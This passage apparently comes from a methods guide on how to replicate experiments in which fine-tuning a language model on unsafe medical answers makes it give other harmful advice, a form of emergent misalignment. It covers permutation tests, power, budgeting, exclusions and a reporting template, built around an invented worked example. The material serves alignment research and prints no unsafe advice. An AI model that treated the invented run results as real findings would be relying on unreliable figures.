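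Variation between training runs could still explain why the correlation isn't higher. For that variation to hide a perfect match, training the same base model twice with different seeds would have to produce patterns of gains that correlate at about 0.24. That seems low, but nobody has measured it.

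## What is the smallest adequate replication plan for a persona transfer experiment?

The smallest replication plan recommended here takes ten fine-tuning runs, five that teach the trait and five that don't. This is a proposal based on the statistics of repeated runs and the spreads that researchers have reported so far, and no research community has adopted it as a standard. This section uses the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues as an example, in which a Qwen model learns to give dangerous medical advice and may then give dangerous do-it-yourself advice.

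### Step 1: Write down the claim and its unit of replication

Persona transfer experiments can test two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. Claim A is that a trait transfers from a source to a target, for example from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice. Claim B is that some measure predicts how much transfers, for example that a trait transfers more between topics that produce similar activations. Testing claim A requires several runs of the same two conditions, and testing claim B requires many different conditions, so an experiment designed for one is usually a poor test of the other.

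The researchers then write down the unit of replication. For claim A, the unit is the fine-tuning run, or the base model if the claim covers language models in general. For claim B, it is whatever each point on the chart represents, such as a topic, persona or model.

Researchers making a claim about a model's internals also have to specify what should recur. Trott lists five possibilities: a component may do the same job in another model, emerge at the same stage of training, sit in the same position, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of the model's weights or activations. He tested timing and position for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia model. The heads tended to emerge after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more. Researchers who expect a "persona direction"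 to recur should therefore say whether they mean the same direction, the same layer, or any direction with the same effect.

### Step 2: For claim A, train at least four runs per arm, and preferably five

The experiment needs two groups of runs, or arms. Both arms need fine-tuning on answers to the same pool of questions, but the answers show the trait in the trained arm and not in the control arm. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also used fine-tuned controls, trained on secure code. The data for a medical control already exist, because Mukherjee and colleagues used both safe and unsafe answers to the same medical questions in a separate experiment on the model's activations.

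The minimum of four comes from the exact permutation test. If the trait made no difference, the labels "trained" and "control" would be arbitrary, and every way of dividing the runs into two groups would be equally likely to give the largest difference. The p-value is the share of all possible divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The real division is included, so the p-value can't be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the number of distinct results for a two-sided test with *n* runs per arm as half the number of ways to choose *n* runs from 2*n*.

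| Runs per arm | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p | Worst p if one trained run doesn't pick up the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

With three runs per arm, the result can't be significant at the usual 5% level, even if every trained run scores higher than every control run. With four it can, but only if the separation is that complete. The last column shows why a fifth run is worth having. If one trained run scores below all the controls and the others score far above them, five runs per arm still give a significant result, but four don't.

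The fifth run also makes it possible to detect smaller effects. If τ is 5 points and each run has 250 responses, the total standard deviation between runs is about 5.6 points. The permutation test then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 16 points with four runs per arm and 12 points with five.

Detecting a much smaller effect, such as a 5-point difference, would take about 20 runs per arm. Collecting more responses per run can't replace most of these runs. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) covers medical trials that assign whole clusters, such as schools or villages, to a treatment. It shows that these trials need a minimum number of clusters to reach the desired power, however large each cluster is. If each fine-tuning run counts as a cluster, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 16 runs per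 arm for a 5-point difference, even with unlimited responses.

#### What to vary

Each run should have its own starting weights, data order and, where possible, dataset. Varying them together takes no more runs than varying one. Mukherjee and colleagues normally train on 2,048 examples but also try sets of up to 6,144, so each run could draw its own 2,048 from the largest set. If a language model writes the training data, each run should get a newly generated set.

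Every run in both arms should have a different seed. If researchers use the same five seeds or datasets in both arms, the runs form pairs, and the exact test must swap labels only within pairs. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so a paired design needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05. The minimum with six is 0.031.

#### Before generalising to other models

Ten runs on Qwen support a claim only about Qwen. Before claiming more, researchers should repeat all ten on a model from another family, because the strength of transfer can differ between families, as it did for OLMo in Mukherjee's experiment. Two families are enough to show that the effect isn't unique to one of them, but not to estimate how common it is.

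For a claim about models in general, it may be better to fine-tune six unrelated models, with one trained run and one control run each. This takes 12 runs, and the six pairs can reach p = 0.031, but the plan gives no reliable result for any one model.

A claim about harmful training data in general also needs more than one format of data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal directions associated with misalignment in Qwen and OLMo models trained on different datasets. Models trained on requests for advice or general chat had similar directions, but these had little in common with the directions from models trained on code. Removing a model's own misalignment direction made it misbehave less, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model made it misbehave more.

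### Step 3: For claim B, spend first on conditions, then on seeds

The number of conditions depends on the size of the correlation that researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the usual formula is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84)/*z*)² + 3, where *z* is Fisher's transformation of the true correlation.

Detecting a true correlation of 0.7 (*z* = 0.867) takes about 14 conditions, and detecting one of 0.5 takes about 29. The formula relies on Fisher's approximation, which *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* derives for independent pairs of normally distributed values, so it is rough for 14 conditions and doesn't apply to pairs of personas that share members. With only seven personas, an 80% chance of detection requires a true correlation of about 0.89.

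These numbers also assume measurements without noise. Noise weakens the observed correlation, so the experiment needs more conditions. The next table assumes that researchers can measure the predictor precisely before fine-tuning, and that a single run measures the amount of transfer with a reliability of 0.6.

| True correlation | Conditions, no noise | Conditions, three runs each | Conditions, one run each |
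|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 18 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 36 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 105 | 144 |

If the only question is whether there is any correlation, one run per condition requires the fewest runs in total. For a true correlation of 0.7, it takes 25 runs, compared with 54 for the three-run design. But reliability can't be estimated from a single run per condition.

Three runs per condition address this problem. If one run has a reliability of 0.6, three runs raise it to 0.82, just above the 80% threshold that Hagmann and colleagues mention as one convention (another calls 75% to 90% "good"). With 14 conditions, three runs each also provide 28 degrees of freedom for estimating τ. If τ is the same in every condition, that is enough to put its true value between about 0.8 and 1.35 times the estimate.

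If the predictor also comes from a fine-tuned model, researchers should measure it and the amount of transfer on different runs. Conditions that use the same base model and question pool can share one set of control runs, since subtracting the same control average from every point doesn't change the correlation. Conditions that use different base models need separate control runs for each model, which doubles the compute.

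### Step 4: Divide the budget between runs and responses

Suppose that a run costs *C*, a response costs *c*, and researchers collect *m* responses from each of *k* runs. The total cost is *k*(*C* + *cm*), and the variance of the average is (τ² + σ²/*m*)/*k*, where σ² is the variance of a single response. Multiplying the two removes *k* and leaves

(τ² + σ²/*m*) × (*C* + *cm*).

This product is the price of a given level of precision. It is lowest at

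*m* = √((*C*/*c*) × (σ²/τ²)).

If a run costs 1,000 times as much as a response, the persona rate is about 20% (σ² = 0.16) and τ is 5 points (τ² = 0.0025), the answer is √(1,000 × 0.16 / 0.0025), or about 250 responses per run. The table covers other values, with the rate still at 20%.

| Cost of a run, in responses | τ = 2 points | τ = 5 points | τ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
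| 1,000 | 630 | 250 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 400 |

A rough guess at τ is good enough. In the main example, reaching the same precision takes only about 8% more resources with half or twice the best number of responses, but 36% more with 1,000 responses.

The same rule appears in work on testing language models, where the expensive unit is a test problem instead of a training run. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) shows that collecting one answer per prompt is best if new prompts are free. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the rule to coding tests and finds that repeated answers become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 answers. A fine-tuning run costs far more than 3.5 responses, so collecting several responses per run is worthwhile.

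The 250 responses should answer 250 different questions, because researchers learn little about the rest of a topic from repeated answers to one question. Mukherjee and colleagues' tests have between 85 and 396 questions per topic, so most are about the right size for this plan. Social advice, with 85 questions, is the exception. At a rate of 20%, its response noise is 4.3 points per run, nearly as large as τ.

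### Step 5: Fix the seeds, exclusions and decision rule in advance

Before the first run, the researchers write down the seeds and a few spares. If a run crashes for a technical reason, they replace it with the next spare. If a run finishes but doesn't show the trait, they keep it in the results, because the rate of such failures is part of what the experiment measures.

Exclusions based on a model's responses need more care. Mukherjee and colleagues drop a test result if at least 25% of the responses are degenerate, such as gibberish or endless repetition. That rule is sensible for fitting a line, but if dangerous training data breaks more models than safe data does, it removes more runs from the dangerous-data arm. The researchers should report how many runs the rule removes from each arm and repeat the analysis with those runs included.

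The decision rule specifies one main outcome, such as the unsafe rate on do-it-yourself questions, and its threshold. It should also require evidence that the model learned the trait, such as an unsafe rate of at least 50% on medical questions in four of the five trained runs. Otherwise, a lack of transfer might only mean that there was little to transfer. To test several targets separately, researchers can divide the 5% threshold by the number of targets. With five runs per arm, results can meet this stricter threshold for up to six targets, while four runs per arm are too few even for two.

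The rule must also define what would count as evidence against transfer, since a nonsignificant result is not enough. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 8 points either way, so this plan can rule out large effects but not small ones.

The test excludes the exploratory run that prompted the study, because selection has probably inflated its result. Researchers can still use that run as a pilot to choose the learning rate, check the judge and measure the cost of a run.

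A pilot is little help in deciding how many runs the experiment needs. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation, but that is as many runs as the whole plan for claim A. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* got useful estimates from two or three rounds of answers, but each round covered many problems, whereas three training runs are only three units. Adjusting the number of runs midway is also risky. Medical trials sometimes do this, but *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that nobody knows when an interim estimate of the variation between clusters is stable enough to use. For a small experiment, it is safer to choose τ from the high end of published values for similar models and keep the number of runs fixed.

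### Step 6: Analyse one average per run

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers fine-tune one base model five times on unsafe medical answers and five times on safe ones. They collect 250 responses per topic from each model.

| Run | Trained arm, unsafe medical | Trained arm, unsafe do-it-yourself | Control arm, unsafe medical | Control arm, unsafe do-it-yourself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
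| 1 | 81.2% | 31.2% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 24.8% | 5.2% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 86.8% | 36.0% | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 41.6% | 12.8% | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 28.4% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Average | 72.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 11.0% |

Four of the five trained runs exceed 50% on medical questions, which meets the experiment's condition for having taught the trait. The difference on do-it-yourself questions is 15.6 points.

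For the permutation test, the researchers count the divisions of the ten do-it-yourself rates that give a difference at least this large. Two of the 126 possible divisions do, the real one and the one that swaps the trained run at 12.8% with the control run at 14.0%, so p = 0.016.

Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different spreads, gives a similar answer. The standard deviation is 8.8 points among the trained runs and 2.2 among the controls, so the standard error of the difference is √(8.8²/5 + 2.2²/5), or about 4.0 points. This gives t = 3.9 with about 4.5 degrees of freedom and p = 0.015. The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 26 points.

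If the researchers wrongly treated all 2,500 do-it-yourself responses as independent, the interval would be 12.6 to 18.6 points. They would reach the same conclusion about whether transfer happened but greatly overstate how precisely they know its size.

Run 4 shows why the rules for excluding runs need to be set in advance. Dropping that run because the trait "didn't take" would raise the difference to 19.1 points and lower the p-value to 0.008.

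The data also give an estimate of τ. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve through repeated modification, uses eight or more runs per configuration and subtracts the variance due to evaluation noise from the variance of the run averages. The same method gives a τ of about 8 points for the trained arm and 1 point for the control arm here. Both estimates are rough because each arm has only five runs.

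The invented experiment supports only the limited conclusion that training this base model on unsafe instead of safe medical answers increases unsafe do-it-yourself advice, probably by 5 to 26 points.

#### Choosing between the tests

The permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it is exact only if the two arms have the same distribution when the trait has no effect. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) explains that equal averages are not enough. The arms of a persona experiment are likely to have unequal spreads, because a control rate near zero has little room to vary. Using the same number of runs in each arm limits the problem. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) offers a stricter threshold for groups with unequal spreads, but with too few runs, that threshold can fall below the smallest possible p-value, so the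 test can never reject the null hypothesis.

Welch's test handles unequal spreads but assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, and a single collapsed run can violate that assumption. With five runs per arm, a reasonable plan is to name the permutation test as the main test, use Welch's method for the confidence interval, and investigate any disagreement between the two.

More runs may still be necessary. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, the difference between two learning algorithms was not significant under Welch's test with five seeds each, but it was with ten seeds each. The paper reports p = 0.0037 for the ten-seed test, although its published averages and standard deviations give about 0.011.

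A mixed model analyses individual responses while allowing for differences between runs and between questions. Hagmann and colleagues use mixed models to test whether the difference between two systems depends on properties of the test items. In a persona experiment, the same approach could show whether transfer is stronger for questions about electricity than for those about paint. It also handles missing responses well. With only a few runs, however, the model may estimate τ as zero by chance and then treat the responses as independent, which is pseudoreplication again.

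A hierarchical bootstrap redraws whole runs and then responses within each run. It is useful for statistics that have no simple formula, but its intervals are too narrow when there are only four or five runs to redraw. Copas and Hooper suggest a minimum of, say, ten clusters per arm because small numbers invalidate some common methods. That threshold is sensible for both of these methods.

Adjusting for information from the training logs can also make comparisons more precise. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) finds that with fewer than 15 runs, estimating the adjustment adds more noise than the adjustment removes. With 50 runs, adjusting for early validation loss narrowed eight of nine intervals. The plan for claim A has too few runs to benefit.

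### Step 7: Report every run

Readers need to know how many models stand behind the result and what changed between them. This template uses the invented experiment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and unit of replication | Unsafe medical training increases unsafe do-it-yourself advice in this base model; unit: fine-tuning run |
| Runs per arm | Five planned, five finished, none excluded |
| Varied between runs | Starting weights of the added matrices, data order, choice of training examples, sampled responses |
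| Kept the same | Base model, pool of training questions, test questions, judge |
| Pilot | One earlier run, left out of the test |
| Individual results | All ten rates shown as points on the main chart |
| Main result | 15.6 points; 95% interval 5 to 26; permutation p = 0.016 |
| What the interval covers | Everything varied between runs |
| What it leaves out | Other base models, test questions and judges |
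| Estimated τ | About 8 points in the trained arm and 1 in the control arm |

The individual results matter most because others can use the ten rates to repeat the analysis with a different test. Researchers who also report an adjusted result should give the unadjusted difference and its interval beside it, as *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* recommends. Saving the responses also lets others rescore them with a second judge without new training.

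### What the plan costs

| Version | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|
| Claim A, one base model | 10 (minimum 8) |
| Claim A, two model families | 20 (minimum 16) |
| Claim A, six unrelated models with one run per arm | 12 |
| Claim B, true correlation of 0.7, three runs per condition | 42 with precise measurements, 54 with a single-run reliability of 0.6 |
| Claim B, true correlation of 0.5, three runs per condition | 87 with precise measurements, 108 with a single-run reliability of 0.6 |

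The claim B figures leave out control runs, which add a few runs if the conditions can share them and double the total if they can't.

Most groups that fine-tune models can afford to test claim A. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports 30 fine-tuning runs on open models, using A100 GPUs. It also reports a cost of $17.42 for each OpenAI fine-tuning run on the Alpaca data. At that price, ten runs would cost about $174 and 54 would cost about $940. Mukherjee and colleagues' sweeps include far more than ten runs, so they could have tested claim A by replacing a few learning rates with repeated runs.

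Claim B requires enough runs to change what researchers attempt. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used 12 open models, two arms and two seeds, or about 48 runs. With GPT-4o as a 13th model, that was close to the right design for its claim about model size. But two runs per arm can't give a permutation p-value below 0.33 for an individual model. The same 48 runs could have tested nearly five models with five runs per arm, but five models would have been far too few to test the correlation with size.

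### What if nobody can afford to retrain the model?

Even a few fine-tuning runs may be infeasible for the largest models, so requiring ten runs of every experiment would exclude much of the research on the models that matter most.

One response is to test the effect on smaller models. Trott analysed every Pythia model in his study on a laptop, because other researchers had already trained and released the models for each seed. Small models can show whether an effect depends on the seed and give a first estimate of τ, but only if they show the effect. Insecure code caused clear misalignment mainly in the largest models tested, so an experiment limited to models of 8 billion parameters would have found little to replicate.

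Researchers can also repeat only the stages that take little compute, such as fine-tuning a released model, generating a teacher's number sequences and training students on them, or measuring one model's preferences and fitting probes to it. These repeats test only the stages after the last one the researchers keep fixed, and their report should name that fixed stage.

If even those are too expensive, the researchers can narrow the claim to the model they have, for example "This model gives dangerous do-it-yourself advice in 27% of cases". For a company deciding whether to release that model, this may be the only claim that matters.
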